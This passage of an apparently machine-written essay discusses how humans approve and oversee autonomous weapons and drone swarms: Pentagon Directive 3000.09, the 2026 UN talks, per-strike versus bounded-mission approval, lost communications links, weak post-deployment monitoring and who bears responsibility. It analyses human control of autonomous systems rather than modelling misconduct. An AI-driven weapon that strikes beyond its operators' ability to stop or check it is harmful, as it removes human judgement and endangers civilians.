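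Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts them into service. The officials have to verify, among other things, that the weapon can complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot complete an attack within those limits, it must stop or get more input from the operator, and when the link is down it can only stop. A weapon that is still within its limits may continue without the link. The directive has no separate rule for a lost link, although it lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against.

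Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. They include weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or unmanned vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, provided an operator can intervene. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. This rule limits drift in the same way as comparing a fleet's plan with the last one the operator approved. It works only if someone recognizes when a software update has changed the weapon substantially.

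Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive may soon change, though not necessarily as its critics want. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

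*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. In them, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

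A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine describes the future, so this statement does not contradict it. But the official did not say which decisions are critical, and someone who approves only the area could also be described as in the loop.

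### The UN talks

Countries have not agreed on a treaty that settles which approvals an autonomous weapon needs. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

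Most of the countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

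The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would not necessarily require a person to approve every strike, since a weapon that attacked only military objects within strict limits might still be legal. The ban on targeting people would apply however small the area in which the weapon operated.

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons, even those that no special treaty covers. The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. One point of dispute is whether a person can meet these duties by approving a mission or must judge each attack.

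### The case for approving every strike

Approving each strike lets a person respond to what is happening around the target. In the quarry, a commander who approved the mission an hour earlier could not have known that a bus would stop beside the truck, and the operator also chose the target before the bus arrived. A person who has to approve the strike itself can wait for the bus to leave, and may recognize something the software has no category for, such as people surrendering.

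The OPS-USERS operators who refused strikes during a temporary ban offer some support, but they were applying a simple rule to simulated targets. Deciding whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm is much harder.

Operators can approve each strike quickly if the drones are already in place. A Ukrainian operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. This is one user's opinion, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from flying and navigating, which software can do before the operator has to decide.

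An approval offers little protection if the operator has neither the time nor the information to refuse. If several drones reach their targets at the same time, some have to wait, or the operator has to approve some strikes at a glance. Operators may also see the wrong information, as they did in 2003 when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In such cases, an approval can make an attack look more carefully considered than it was.

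Having the operator control fewer drones or approve their strikes one at a time is reasonable for an attack on a parked truck, which can usually wait. It does not work well for a ship under attack from several missiles, where a minute's delay could kill the crew. It also does not help when the enemy has jammed the link, because no approval can reach the drone.

### The case for approving a bounded mission

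The alternative is for a person to approve a mission with limits on its area, duration and targets, and let the weapons choose within those limits. Many of the arguments for this resemble those for setting limits in advance for civil fleets, but an armed fleet also has an enemy with reason to attack the approval process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, identifies the link to the operator as a critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. If electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts that link, most of these systems crash or drift off course.

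Bondar and Mande also point out that a typical strike with one small drone currently takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides to attack. They argue that the United States cannot avoid the issue by waiting, because Russia is already using more autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from them. They propose that the United States first gain experience in military exercises, under conditions it controls.

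Software could fly the drones while one person approves each strike, so the need for fewer people does not by itself justify giving up that approval. The possible loss of communications is a stronger reason to give it up, because a drone that must receive approval just before a strike cannot attack without a working link.

The strongest objection to bounded missions is that a boundary limits where a weapon may attack but not who will be there. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Time limits help more in some places than in others. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the quarry at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is about 8% during a ten-minute mission and about 78% during a three-hour mission.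 In a busy town, civilians are already present when the mission starts, so even a very short time limit would not keep them out of the area.

Limits also cannot correct errors in the information the commander based the mission on. Fink and Westlake, who favour more autonomy, warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once drones enter contested airspace and communications begin to fail. Autonomy can then make the resulting harm happen faster.

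Bounded missions depend especially on good testing and monitoring, because no person checks the individual strikes. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

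The survey is too small to show how common these problems are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were not weapons. But if nobody monitors a weapon after deployment, the Pentagon may not learn that limits which worked in tests are failing in the field.

The case for bounded missions is therefore strongest where civilians are unlikely to be present, the targets are easy to identify and waiting would be deadly, as when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles. It is much weaker for attacks on vehicles or people near a town. The mission's duration and area also matter, so whoever approves it should have to justify these limits as well as the choice of weapon.

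### Responsibility for a swarm's acts

Responsibility is harder to establish when several people and programs contribute to one attack. In the quarry case, an analyst reported the trucks, a commander sent the drones, and an operator marked one truck as a target. Software then replaced the first drone with a slower one, following a rule that engineers had written and officials had approved. If the second drone kills people who arrived during the delay, no one involved will have decided to attack under the conditions at the time of the strike.

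US policy assigns responsibility to people rather than software. Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under the White House memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies also remain accountable for meeting its obligations on civil liberties and the law. But a commander can be accountable for a particular death without having had the information or the means to prevent it.

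An operator who loses the link to a drone after choosing a target can't stop the strike if the drone is designed to continue. The engineers who designed it that way and the officials who accepted the design could have required it to turn away, so they should share responsibility for the attack with the operator. The commander who used the drone also shares responsibility if they knew how it would behave after losing the link.

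Bondar and Mande argue that the US definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that coordinates a fleet, if the software can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Otherwise, reviewers might concentrate on the drones and miss the software that selects their targets. A single update to that software could change the behaviour of the whole fleet without any change to the drones.

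However, they also suggest that the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. This much broader test might include a program that only plans routes or draws an analyst's attention to a vehicle. If every such program needed senior approval, the officials, like overloaded operators, could receive too many requests to review any of them properly.

Investigators also need a record of what each person approved. For the quarry, the record should include the picture on the operator's screen, the time of the decision and the later change of drone. The directive requires technology that the relevant staff can audit, but keeping a full record is difficult when a drone destroys itself in the attack. If the link has failed, the drone cannot send its last pictures or decisions before it explodes. Investigators may then know which target the operator approved,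 but not whether the drone hit that target or mistook something else for it.
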